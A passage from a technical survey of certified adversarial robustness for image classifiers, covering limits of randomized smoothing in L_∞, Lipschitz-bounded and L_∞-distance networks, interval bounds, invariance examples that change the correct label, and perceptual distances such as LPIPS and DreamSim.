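For σ = 0.5 and votes of 0.9 and 0.1, this limits the L_∞ radius to 5.1/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.73/255 on ImageNet. Gaussian noise with the √d conversion achieves 2.9/255 and 0.42/255, so no other independent noise of the same strength could double these radii. Uniform noise does far worse. Kumar and colleagues showed that its L_∞ radius is below 2λ/d however one-sided the vote. At the same strength, that bound is 0.14/255 on CIFAR-10.

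Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, dropped the assumption of independence and studied how much noise is needed to certify a radius ε. For the certificate to work for every base classifier f, the noise distribution must overlap heavily with every shifted copy the attacker can produce. Otherwise some f could distinguish the two distributions and change its output. They proved that for p > 2, the noise variance in at least 99% of the pixels must grow at least in proportion to ε²d^(1 − 2/p), which is ε²d for L_∞. Since pixel values have a fixed range, the noise eventually hides the image as d grows.

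But the constants in this theorem are loose. For an L_∞ radius of 8/255 on ImageNet with votes of 0.9 and 0.1, it requires an average noise level of about 0.24, which a classifier can tolerate. Gaussian noise would need σ = 9.5, more than nine times the brightness range of a pixel. The theorem describes how the required noise grows with d, but doesn't by itself rule out a better noise distribution at ImageNet's size. Blum and colleagues nevertheless concluded that certifying in L_2 and dividing by √d is almost the best that smoothing can do for L_∞. This helps explain why converted L_2 certificates have been so competitive in that norm.

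Yang and colleagues proved the most general limit, which holds even if the noise distribution varies from input to input. No smoothing method that uses only the vote shares can remain useful while certifying an L_∞ radius larger than a constant times 1/√d, or an L_1 or L_2 radius larger than a constant. "Useful" means that for any two inputs at distance 1 or more, some classifier can still tell them apart after the noise is added. The proof covers two labels, but it extends to current methods for many labels because those methods compare only the top two labels.

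Although they call this usefulness condition very mild, in L_∞ it applies to two images that differ in a single pixel, which a classifier of photographs has no need to distinguish. Cohen and colleagues had observed that classifiers can tolerate more noise in images with higher resolution. For example, averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image gives a 56 × 56 image and divides the standard deviation of the noise by 4, so a classifier that does this can tolerate four times as much noise in the larger image. The L_2 radius and √d are then both four times as large, so the higher resolution leaves the L_∞ radius unchanged.

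All three limits are on what can be proved from the votes, so faster algorithms cannot remove them.

### Using more information than the vote

The limits come from worst-case classifiers that produce the observed vote shares. Measuring more about f than its vote shares can rule out some of these classifiers. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) reviews several methods that do this. Double sampling takes a second vote with noise from a truncated distribution, and can provably certify L_2 radii that grow in proportion to √d. Such growth would cancel the loss from converting to L_∞. Other methods use the gradient of the vote share at x, or higher derivatives.

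These methods need even more computation than ordinary smoothing. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier "full-information" method as 100 times slower than methods that use only the vote. Kumari and colleagues report that the gains from local information, such as gradients, are bounded.

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, split an image into two smaller images that share no pixels and smoothed a separate classifier on each. If the smaller images have certified L_2 radii R₁ and R₂, the whole image has radius (R₁ + R₂)/√2. When both votes are as confident as a vote on the whole image would be, this radius is √2 times the one from smoothing the whole image, but each classifier receives only part of the image. Under the formula of Cohen and colleagues, the L_2 radius doesn't depend on d when σ and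 the votes are fixed. Xia and colleagues present their method as a remedy for an L_2 radius that declines as 1/√d, but their illustration of that decline sets σ to 1/√d.

### Lipschitz-bounded networks and orthogonal layers

A Lipschitz-bounded network can be certified without sampling. Once L is known, one run of the network gives the score gap, and dividing it by L · 2^(1/q), as before, gives the certified radius. A large gap alone does not guarantee robustness. Brau and colleagues show an ordinary network whose gap of 10.2 at a CIFAR-10 image falls to zero within an L_2 distance of about 0.07, while a network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

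Designers multiply the Lipschitz constants of the layers to get an upper bound on L. This works in any norm, but the bound can be far too large, because the input change that one layer stretches most may not produce the change that the next layer stretches most. The bound is tightest when each layer preserves lengths. In L_2, orthogonal matrices do this, and they include all rotations and reflections, so the network has plenty of freedom to mix its inputs.

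The same layers give loose bounds in L_∞, where the Lipschitz constant of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. A rotation of the plane by 45 degrees has rows of about (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), so its constant is 1 in L_2 and √2, or about 1.41, in L_∞. Ten of these rotations amount to a rotation by 90 degrees, which swaps the two coordinates and flips one sign. Its true constant in L_∞ is 1, but the product bound is (√2)^10 = 32. A certified radius based on this bound would be 32 times too small.

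Switching to matrices that preserve L_∞ lengths doesn't solve the problem. A matrix that preserves a norm must map the norm's ball onto itself. Every rotation does this to a disc, but only quarter turns and a few reflections do it to a square. In any number of dimensions, matrices that preserve L_∞ or L_1 lengths can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs, so layers built from them cannot combine one pixel with another.

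Brau and colleagues describe three ways of keeping weights orthogonal. The first adds a penalty to the training loss, which makes the weights only approximately orthogonal. The second uses a formula to turn unconstrained parameters into an orthogonal matrix each time the network runs. The third, which LipNeXt by Hu and colleagues uses, is an optimizer whose steps stay within the set of orthogonal matrices. Each training step then takes little enough computation for networks of LipNeXt's size.

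The rest of LipNeXt also depends on L_2. Hu and colleagues proved that an ordinary single-channel convolution preserves L_2 lengths only if it just shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. They therefore replaced convolutions with shifts and added orthogonal matrices around them to mix the channels. Before computing the final scores, the network summarizes each channel by its L_2 length. Certifying LipNeXt directly in L_∞ would require a different architecture.

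### Networks built for L_∞

One such architecture is the L_∞-distance net. An ordinary neuron computes a weighted sum, whereas a neuron in this network computes

> ‖x − w‖_∞ + b,

where the vector w and the number b are learned. By the triangle inequality, the output cannot change by more than the L_∞ distance between two inputs. Every neuron therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in L_∞, and so does a network made of them. For p = ∞, q is 1, and the certified radius is half the gap between the two highest scores.

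An ordinary network can satisfy the same constraint if the absolute weights in each row add up to at most 1, but this can reduce its expressive power. For example, the absolute value |t| has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and is usually built from ReLU units as ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). The two output weights add up to 2, so the constraint forces the network to halve them, and it computes |t|/2. Halving a score gap this way halves the certificate. Brau and colleagues report more generally that ReLU networks with norm constraints cannot represent the absolute value without shrinking gradients. They also note that residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, allow ReLU networks with L = 1 to approximate any function with that Lipschitz constant.

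An L_∞-distance neuron computes |t| exactly with w = 0 and b = 0. GroupSort, an activation that sorts small groups of values, can also compute |t|, because |t| is the larger of t and −t. According to Brau and colleagues, GroupSort networks with constrained weights can approximate every single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The proof works in L_∞ and doesn't carry over directly to L_2, so this result favours L_∞.

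Training may not find a function even if the network can represent it. The output of an L_∞-distance neuron depends only on the coordinate where x and w differ most. For any one input, the gradient is therefore usually nonzero for only one entry of w, which makes training slow.

### Interval bounds

Other methods take a trained network and track which values each layer can produce, given all the inputs in the ball. Interval bounds are the simplest of these. They store a lowest and a highest possible value for every neuron. If input i lies within r_i of a centre c_i, then a neuron with weights w and bias b lies within

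> |w₁|r₁ + … + |w_d|r_d

of w·c + b. A ReLU unit never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to both ends of the interval gives the new interval. The certificate holds if, at the last layer, the lowest possible score of the predicted label is above the highest possible score of every other label.

Interval bound propagation computes an interval for each coordinate, and these intervals together describe a box. An L_∞ ball is a box, so the method represents it exactly at the input, but later layers can introduce error. Suppose two pixels each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, one neuron computes their sum and another computes their difference. The intervals are 0.8 to 1.2 and −0.2 to 0.2. If the next layer adds the two neurons, the method gives 0.6 to 1.4. The true result is twice the first pixel, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The computed interval is too wide because the method does not track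 that both neurons depend on the same pixels. Such errors accumulate over many layers, so designers usually train the network to keep the intervals narrow.

For L_2 perturbations, the method's box is already a very loose fit at the input. The smallest box containing an L_2 ball of radius ε is the L_∞ ball of radius ε, whose corners are √d times as far from the centre as the surface of the L_2 ball. A better approach computes the exact range of each neuron in the first layer, w·x + b ± ε‖w‖_2, but the method still uses a box from then on.

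### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

Attention, the central operation in transformers, replaces each token (an item of the input, such as a piece of a word or a patch of an image) with a weighted average of all the tokens, and the weights depend on products between tokens. Brau and colleagues report that standard attention is not Lipschitz in any L_p norm, so it can't be part of a Lipschitz-bounded network in any of these norms.

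A case with three tokens shows why dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz bound. The tokens are the numbers s, t and −t, and all the learned weights are 1. The output for the first token is an average of the three numbers, with attention weights proportional to e^(s·s), e^(s·t) and e^(−s·t). At s = 0 the attention weights are equal and the output is 0. A small increase in s changes the output by about (1 + 2t²)/3 times as much. This factor grows without limit as t increases, from 67 at t = 10 to 6,667 at t = 100. A different L_p norm doesn't help, because on a fixed number of coordinates it changes the factor by at most a constant multiple.

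If the tokens stay within a fixed range, attention has a finite Lipschitz constant, but it can be too large to give a useful certificate. One variant of attention replaces the dot products with squared distances, which gives a finite constant that grows with sequence length. Brau and colleagues know of no Lipschitz-bounded transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem because it makes no assumptions about the network inside f.

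### Certified accuracies by norm and radius

The table lists certified accuracies from methods that work in different norms. The LipNeXt results are from Hu and colleagues, and the smoothing results are from Cohen and colleagues for L_2 and Yang and colleagues for L_1. The L_∞ result is from the network that Jiang and colleagues trained only for that norm.

| Dataset | Method | Norm | Radius | Certified accuracy |
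|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt (2026) | L_2 | 0.14 (36/255) | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt (2026) | L_2 | 0.28 (72/255) | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt (2026) | L_2 | 0.42 (108/255) | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Training with output bounds (2024) | L_∞ | 0.03 (8/255) | 36.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, uniform noise (2020) | L_1 | 4 | 33% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt (2026) | L_2 | 0.14 (36/255) | 41.2% |
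| ImageNet | LipNeXt (2026) | L_2 | 1 | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, Gaussian noise (2019) | L_2 | 1 | 37% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, uniform noise (2020) | L_1 | 4 | 39% |

These percentages do not rank the methods, because most rows cover different sets of changes. On CIFAR-10, for example, the L_2 ball of radius 36/255 and the L_∞ ball of radius 8/255 each contain changes that the other excludes, so 81.7% for the first and 36.3% for the second do not show which network is safer.

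The two ImageNet results at an L_2 radius of 1 cover the same ball, and smoothing certified more images there even in 2019. Hu and colleagues note that later smoothing methods improved on this by removing the noise with a diffusion model before classifying. The evidence behind the two results differs, however. Cohen and colleagues tested certification on a sample of 500 images, running the network 100,000 times on each, and each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The sample size can't explain the gap of 15 percentage points between the results, but Hu and colleagues argue that even such a small chance of error is unacceptable in security-critical uses. LipNeXt needs only one run per image, and in theory its certificates carry no such chance of error.

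A Lipschitz certificate is only as reliable as the arithmetic used to compute it. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz-based method, that found exploitable flaws in its reference code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that radius. One common method for estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues add that LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers, so whether its constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole process.

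Even within one norm, the ranking of networks can depend on the radius. The two LipNeXt results on ImageNet come from separate networks, each trained for its own radius. On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues also compared networks trained without the synthetic images used for the results in the table. At a radius of 36/255, the larger of two LipNeXt networks certified 73.2% of the test images, the smaller one 71.2%, and an older design called AOL 64.0%. At 108/255 the order reversed, with AOL at 49.0%, the smaller LipNeXt network at 45.9%, and the larger one at 43.3%.

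## When a certified ball contains inputs with a different correct label

If a classifier is right at the centre of a certified ball but another input in the ball has a different correct label, the certificate is still valid but guarantees a wrong answer at that input. Robust accuracy misses this error because it compares the prediction with the correct label only at the centre. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) distinguishes two definitions of robustness. Constant-in-the-ball robustness requires the correct label at the centre and the same prediction everywhere else in the ball. Exact-in-the-ball robustness, which researchers have studied much less, requires the correct label at every point. A classifier can satisfy both only if every input in the ball has the same correct label.

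### What people see inside an L_p ball

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, concluded that closeness in L_p is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. It would be necessary if every image that looks like x were within ε of x, and sufficient if every image within ε of x looked like x.

Two images can look alike without being close in L_p distance, as with the one-pixel shift described earlier. Sharif and colleagues take two examples from earlier work, both CIFAR-10 photographs that were slightly rotated and shifted. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values differ from the original, the L_2 distance is at least 15.83, and the L_∞ distance is at least 0.87 out of a possible 1.

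To test sufficiency, they recruited 399 people in the United States and asked each to label 25 small images, choosing from ten labels. One group saw unaltered images, and a second saw images that an attack had altered to fool a neural network. A third saw images with changes of about the same size, designed to mislead people as well as the network. For L_0, a member of the team edited 75 MNIST digits by hand. For L_2 and L_∞, an algorithm altered 100 CIFAR-10 photographs while lowering a standard score of visual similarity. The table gives the share of labels that people got right.

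| Distance | Size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_0 (MNIST) | 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L_2 (CIFAR-10) | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L_∞ (CIFAR-10) | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L_0 result is the clearest. People were about as confident in their answers for the edited digits as for the originals, so they saw a different digit. In the L_2 and L_∞ studies, confidence fell to about 3 out of 5, which suggests that many of the photographs had become unclear rather than clearly showing something else.

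The radii are also large. An L_∞ change of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255, and an L_2 change of 6 is six times the largest L_2 radius in the table of certified accuracies above. Sharif and colleagues chose 6 because they found no established limit. They accepted that closeness might be sufficient at lower thresholds, but noted that attacks might then fail to fool the network.

### Invariance examples

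Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that this problem affects certified models. They assumed a labelling oracle O, which gives each input its correct label or declares that it has none. In their experiments, a group of people played this role. For a classifier f and a correctly classified input x, they defined two kinds of failure:

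- A sensitivity example is an input x′ within ε of x for which f(x′) ≠ f(x). This is the usual adversarial example, and the definition assumes that a change of size ε leaves the correct label alone.
- An invariance example is an input x′ within ε of x for which f(x′) = f(x), although O(x′) is a different label from O(x).

Without the limit ε, any image that the model wrongly assigns to x's class would count as an invariance example. A certificate of radius ε rules out sensitivity examples at x. It also means that every input in the ball with a different correct label is an invariance example.

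*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, illustrates this with a simple classifier. The classifier turns every pixel of an MNIST digit black or white, depending on whether its brightness exceeds 0.5, and then classifies the result. This makes it very robust in L_∞, because the first step removes most changes. But that step can also remove meaningful changes. If someone turns a 1 into a 4 by adding grey strokes of brightness 0.4, the first step erases the strokes and leaves a 1 to be classified.

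Tramèr and colleagues looked for such images without relying on any particular model. Their automated method rotated, shifted, sheared and resized the MNIST training digits by amounts that preserve the label. For each of 100 test digits, it searched the transformed digits for a close match with a chosen different label, such as a 7 or a 4 if the test digit was a 1. It then moved every pixel value in the test digit toward the match's, by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One researcher also altered 50 random test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the same limit.

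Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit agreed on a label other than the original. At an L_∞ radius of 0.3, 21% of the automated alterations and 26% of the hand-made ones succeeded. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. A similar automated method for L_0 succeeded on 55% of digits, and the successful alterations changed an average of about 26 of the 784 pixels.

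They gave the digits to a model with a certified accuracy of 87% at an L_∞ radius of 0.4. The model agreed with people on about 60% of the automated examples at that radius (the paper gives both 60% and 63%). It agreed with them on 12% of the hand-made examples, about the same as random guessing among ten digits. The certificate's proof is correct. The model returned the original test label for 96% of the automated examples, but for many of them that label was no longer right.

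The hand-made examples started from random test digits, so they also limit other models. For 88% of those digits, any model certified at radius 0.4 must give a wrong answer somewhere in the ball.

Robust training made this kind of error more common. On automatically generated examples at radius 0.3 that had changed people's answers, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that radius never did. Even networks trained at radii of 0.1 or less did worse than the ordinary one. These comparisons use few images, all from one simple dataset. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only vision task on which anyone had trained models to be robust at large radii.

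Ordinary testing does not reveal the problem, because a dataset can contain features that predict the label without determining it. In MNIST, for example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and it remains one after L_∞ changes of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which the correct label is the sign of a feature x₁, which is always 0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, x₂, is 1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as x₁ in the training and test data. A classifier that uses only x₂ has almost perfect robust accuracy at an L_∞ radius of 0.99. But a change just above 0.5 reverses the sign of x₁ and therefore the correct label, so every ball of that radius contains an input that the classifier mislabels.

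Training on rotated and shifted digits made the MNIST models agree with people more often, but those trained for large radii still did worse than the ordinary network. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that no method had yet improved resistance to invariance examples while preserving resistance to the usual adversarial examples.

### Why a misaligned distance has no good radius

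Choosing a better radius does not always help. Suppose that the correct label of a two-pixel image is "left" if the left pixel is brighter and "right" if the right pixel is. The image (0.5, 0.4) is labeled "left". Brightening both pixels by 0.4 gives (0.9, 0.8), which is still "left" but is at an L_∞ distance of 0.4 from the original. The image (0.44, 0.46) is labeled "right" and is at a distance of 0.06. Every L_∞ ball around (0.5, 0.4) that contains the brightened image therefore also contains an image with a different correct label.

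Tramèr and colleagues stated this generally. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every input x, all inputs with the same label as x are closer to x than any input with a different label. Now take an x at which the distance is misaligned. Let x₂ be the closest input with a different label, at distance ε*, and let x₁ be an input with the same label as x that lies farther away than x₂. There are two options:

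- With a radius below ε*, the guarantee doesn't cover x₁, so the model may change its answer there although the correct label is the same.
- With a radius of ε* or more, the ball contains x₂, so a model that is robust throughout the ball must get x₂ wrong.

In their ImageNet example, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple is an L_2 change of 19, and random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A model that is robust within a radius of 19 must label the pineapple image a goldfinch, but any smaller radius does not cover the noise.

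A large radius is worse than a small one because it makes an error at x₂ certain. With a small radius, x₁ has no guarantee, but the model may still classify it correctly.

### Lemma 4 and its proof

An aligned distance would avoid this choice, but Lemma 4 in the paper states that constructing one is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with the oracle. The proof shows how to construct either one from the other.

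First, suppose someone has an aligned distance. They can store one correctly labelled example of each class (ten digits for MNIST) and give each new input x the label of the nearest stored example. Alignment means that the stored example with the same correct label as x is closer to x than all the others are, so this nearest-neighbour classifier is never wrong.

For the other direction, suppose that someone has a perfect classifier f. Define the distance between two inputs as 0 if f gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. Any two inputs with the same correct label are then at distance 0, and any two with different labels are at distance 1, so the distance is aligned. (It is a pseudometric, because different images of the same digit are at distance 0.)

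Researchers with an aligned distance would not need to train a classifier, let alone certify one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that, in general, we cannot hope to have such a distance.

### What the lemma leaves open

Alignment is a much stronger condition than a certificate needs. Under an aligned distance, any photograph of a dog is closer to every other photograph of a dog than to any photograph of a cat. A certificate protects only right answers if the correct label stays the same within the radius. The nearest-neighbour proof relies on comparisons between images that may be far apart, so it doesn't rule out a distance that is reliable only for small changes.

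The lemma also does not rule out a distance that is better than L_∞ but still imperfect. In the two-pixel example, let the contrast of an image be its left brightness minus its right brightness, and let the distance between two images be the difference in their contrasts. The image (0.5, 0.4) is then at distance 0 from the brightened image (0.9, 0.8) and 0.12 from the "right" image (0.44, 0.46). A ball of radius 0.09 around (0.5, 0.4) contains every image with the same contrast, whatever its brightness, and no image with a different correct label. This distance is not aligned, because (0.9, 0.1) is also a "left" but is 0.7 away. Later work has used perceptual distances to look for partial improvements of this kind for real images.

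Nearest-neighbour classification of photographs by L_∞ distance works very poorly, with an error rate of about 82% on CIFAR-10 reported in *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024). (The table heading calls this figure accuracy, but the text treats it as an error rate.) Even so, images from different classes are far apart compared with the usual radii. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) found that the smallest L_∞ distance between two training images with different labels was 0.212 for CIFAR-10, almost seven times the usual radius of 0.031, and 0.737 for MNIST. The paper also proves that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier assigns each image's label to every point in the ball of radius r around it.

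However, their measurements cover only the images in the datasets, not the altered images between them. For MNIST, r is about 0.37, so by this theorem some classifier has perfect robust accuracy on the training digits at a radius of 0.3. Yet at that radius, 26% of the hand-made alterations by Tramèr and colleagues changed the label that people gave. A classifier that kept the original digit's label throughout the ball would mislabel those altered images, even though the classes in the dataset are well separated.

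The radius can also vary from input to input. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) argues that a large radius doesn't suit inputs near a class boundary, while inputs far from any boundary could have more protection. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes requiring a constant prediction around an input only as far as the best possible classifier's prediction stays constant. This avoids forced errors by definition, but nobody knows the best possible classifier for photographs, so researchers have to estimate the radius.

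### How often the label changes at 8/255

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) compared several L_∞ radii on CIFAR-10 and described changes of 8/255 as imperceptible. At 16/255, some attacked images looked unchanged, but others had partly changed class, such as a frog that looked somewhat like a deer. At 32/255, attacks often changed the label that a person would give. Standard adversarial training at 16/255 still teaches the model to call the partly changed image a frog. Raising the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered one method's accuracy on unaltered images from 81% to 65%. Addepalli and colleagues reduced this conflict by training separately on altered images that probably keep their label and on those that probably don't.

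Two years later, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that 8/255 is not entirely safe either. They trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted formulas that predict robustness from model size, dataset size and image quality. Their best network correctly classified 73.71% of the CIFAR-10 test images under attack, a record at the time. But the formulas predict that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfect synthetic data.

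To find out why, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can also interpret images, rated them. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, average human accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The researchers attribute the plateau to the roughly 10% of attacked images that they estimate no longer fit their original label.

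The study supports a somewhat lower figure. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This rule made 727 images invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. Some of the raters' errors also had nothing to do with the attack. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unattacked versions, which implies that they misread more than a tenth of the unattacked ones too.

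In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people and the network saw the same wrong object. These "deceptive" images make up about 2.8% of the test set and come closest to having a different correct label. The rest were ambiguous, with no clearly right answer. The attack was trying to fool a network, not to change what people see, so a deliberate search for label changes, like the one on MNIST, might find them in more of the balls.

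Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that three raters from the same team are a small sample, and the later evidence is also thin. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes showing a lecture audience two images that a robust model had misclassified under attack at 8/255. The audience mostly chose the same labels as the model, calling a house a road and a sea a mountain. The demonstration was informal and used two selected images and a short list of possible answers, so it shows that such images exist but not how common they are.

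A statistical estimate also points to a limit below 100%. Some images have no certain label, such as a blurry animal that could be a cat or a dog, and requiring a constant prediction over a ball spreads this uncertainty to neighbouring images. In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) calculated that this prevents any classifier from exceeding a certified accuracy of 67.49% on CIFAR-10. The best method in 2023 reached 62.84%. The calculated limit depends on how they estimated the overlap between classes, whereas the human study tested the altered images directly.

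### Small radii as a minimum requirement

Defenders of L_p certificates accept that these certificates don't cover every attack. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, call L_p robustness a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters. If a change is too small to affect the correct label, a model that changes its answer must be wrong before or after the change. A model that isn't robust at a small radius therefore makes errors, although robustness at that radius doesn't prove that the model is safe.

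They also argue that a certificate based on meaning would be worse, because nobody can write down a general definition of when two images mean the same thing. Such a certificate would have to rely on a second model to judge similarity, and an attacker could then fool both models at once. L_p methods can also help with some changes that are large in L_p distance. For example, researchers can describe a rotation by its angle and certify a small range of angles.

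This defence requires a small enough radius. Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on a model's accuracy under attack, but only if the correct label is constant within ε of every unaltered input. They consider this assumption mild and cite the class separation that Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured, but that separation doesn't show that altered images keep their correct label. At a radius of 0.4 on MNIST, the assumption fails for most digits. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it fails for at least a few percent of images, and a model that labelled their altered versions as people do would lose robust accuracy. The share can't be higher at 2/255, the radius that Croce and Hein certified, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one.

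## Perceptual and task-based distances for images

An L_p ball small enough to be safe leaves out many changes that people barely notice, such as a one-pixel shift. Researchers have therefore tried to replace L_p norms with distances that depend on what people see or on the classification task. They build or train perceptual distances to match human judgements of which images look alike. The leading ones use neural networks and match these judgements better than L_p norms do, but attackers can fool these networks just as they can fool the classifier.

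### How LPIPS compares two images

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares two images by the activations they produce inside an image classifier. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. The computation has four steps:

1. Run both images through a trained network, such as the early image classifier AlexNet, and record the activations (outputs) of several layers. Each layer gives a grid with a list of numbers at every position.
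2. Rescale each list to Euclidean length 1.
3. At each position, subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each difference by a weight, and add up the squares.
4. Average these sums over the positions in each layer, then add the layers together.

As a formula, this is

> d(x, x₀) = Σ_l 1/(H_l W_l) · Σ_{h,w} ‖w_l ⊙ (ŷ^l_{hw} − ŷ^l_{0,hw})‖_2²,

where ŷ^l_{hw} and ŷ^l_{0,hw} are the two images' rescaled lists at position (h, w) of layer l, H_l and W_l are the height and width of the grid, w_l holds the weights, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

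Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to human judgements of small image patches. People saw a patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. They often disagreed, so a person would score only 73.9% on average at matching the other people's choices, while guessing would score 50%. L_2 scored 63.2%. AlexNet's activations scored 68.9% even without fitted weights, about halfway between L_2 and people.

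The formula adds squared distances, so it can violate the triangle inequality. For example, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. Zhang and colleagues note that human similarity judgements may not form a metric either, since they depend on context. A red circle can seem closer to a red square or to a blue circle, depending on whether colour or shape matters.

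Work on robustness often drops the weights and takes the square root, which gives

> d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖_2.

Here φ(x) is a vector of all the rescaled activations, with each layer divided by √(H_l W_l). This version obeys the triangle inequality, but it is only a pseudometric because two different images can produce the same activations. With five layers of AlexNet, the distance is at most √10, about 3.2.

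### DreamSim and whole images

LPIPS works on small patches. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) objected that it captures colour and texture but misses layout, pose and content. They used an image generator to make about 20,000 triplets, each with a reference image and two variants, asked people which variant was more like the reference, and kept only the triplets on which everyone agreed.

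DreamSim joins the outputs of three large vision networks (DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP) into one vector f(x), called an embedding. The distance between two images is

> d(x, x′) = 1 − cos(f(x), f(x′)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. Fu and colleagues tuned the networks so that the variant people chose came out closer to the reference than the other variant, by a set margin. The tuned distance agreed with people on 96.16% of the test triplets. This figure isn't comparable with the 68.9% for AlexNet, because the DreamSim test contains no triplets that divided people.

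Like the original LPIPS formula, DreamSim can break the triangle inequality. Two embeddings at right angles are at distance 1, but each is only 0.29 from an embedding halfway between them, for a total of 0.58. Tuning improved DreamSim's agreement with the patch judgements that Zhang and colleagues collected, but reduced its agreement with human judgements about object categories. A classifier's correct label usually depends on the category, so a distance that matches people's impressions of appearance may not be the right one for a certificate.

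The embeddings can also change without an attacker. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of ordinary edit, such as JPEG compression and blurring, to the inputs of six networks from the CLIP and DINO v2 families. The networks often gave quite different embeddings for edited versions of the same image. One kind of blur lowered the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier built on the embeddings by 9.4%. Some change is appropriate, since a heavily blurred photograph looks different, but the loss of accuracy suggests that the embeddings also lose information about the label. The study did not test DreamSim's tuned networks.

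### Perceptual adversarial training

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses LPIPS to define a threat model. Ideally, the attacker could make any change to an image x that people cannot see. Nobody can compute the set of all such changes, so the paper instead allows any image x′ whose LPIPS distance from x, ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖_2, is at most ε. The paper's strongest attack searches for an image that the classifier gets wrong and applies a penalty whenever this distance exceeds ε. Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of this attack to generate training images.

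They tested the method on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, using five types of attack that were not part of the training:

- L_∞ changes to the pixels
- L_2 changes to the pixels
- JPEG attacks, which alter the frequencies that JPEG compression stores
- spatial attacks, which bend the image slightly
- recolouring attacks, which shift its colours

The table gives accuracy in percent. "All five" is the union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under each of the five attacks. The last column gives accuracy under the strongest LPIPS attack. In the third row, LPIPS uses activations from the network being trained, and in the fourth row it uses activations from a fixed AlexNet.

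| Training | Unaltered | L_∞ | L_2 | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring | All five | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| L_2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| Perceptual, own network | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
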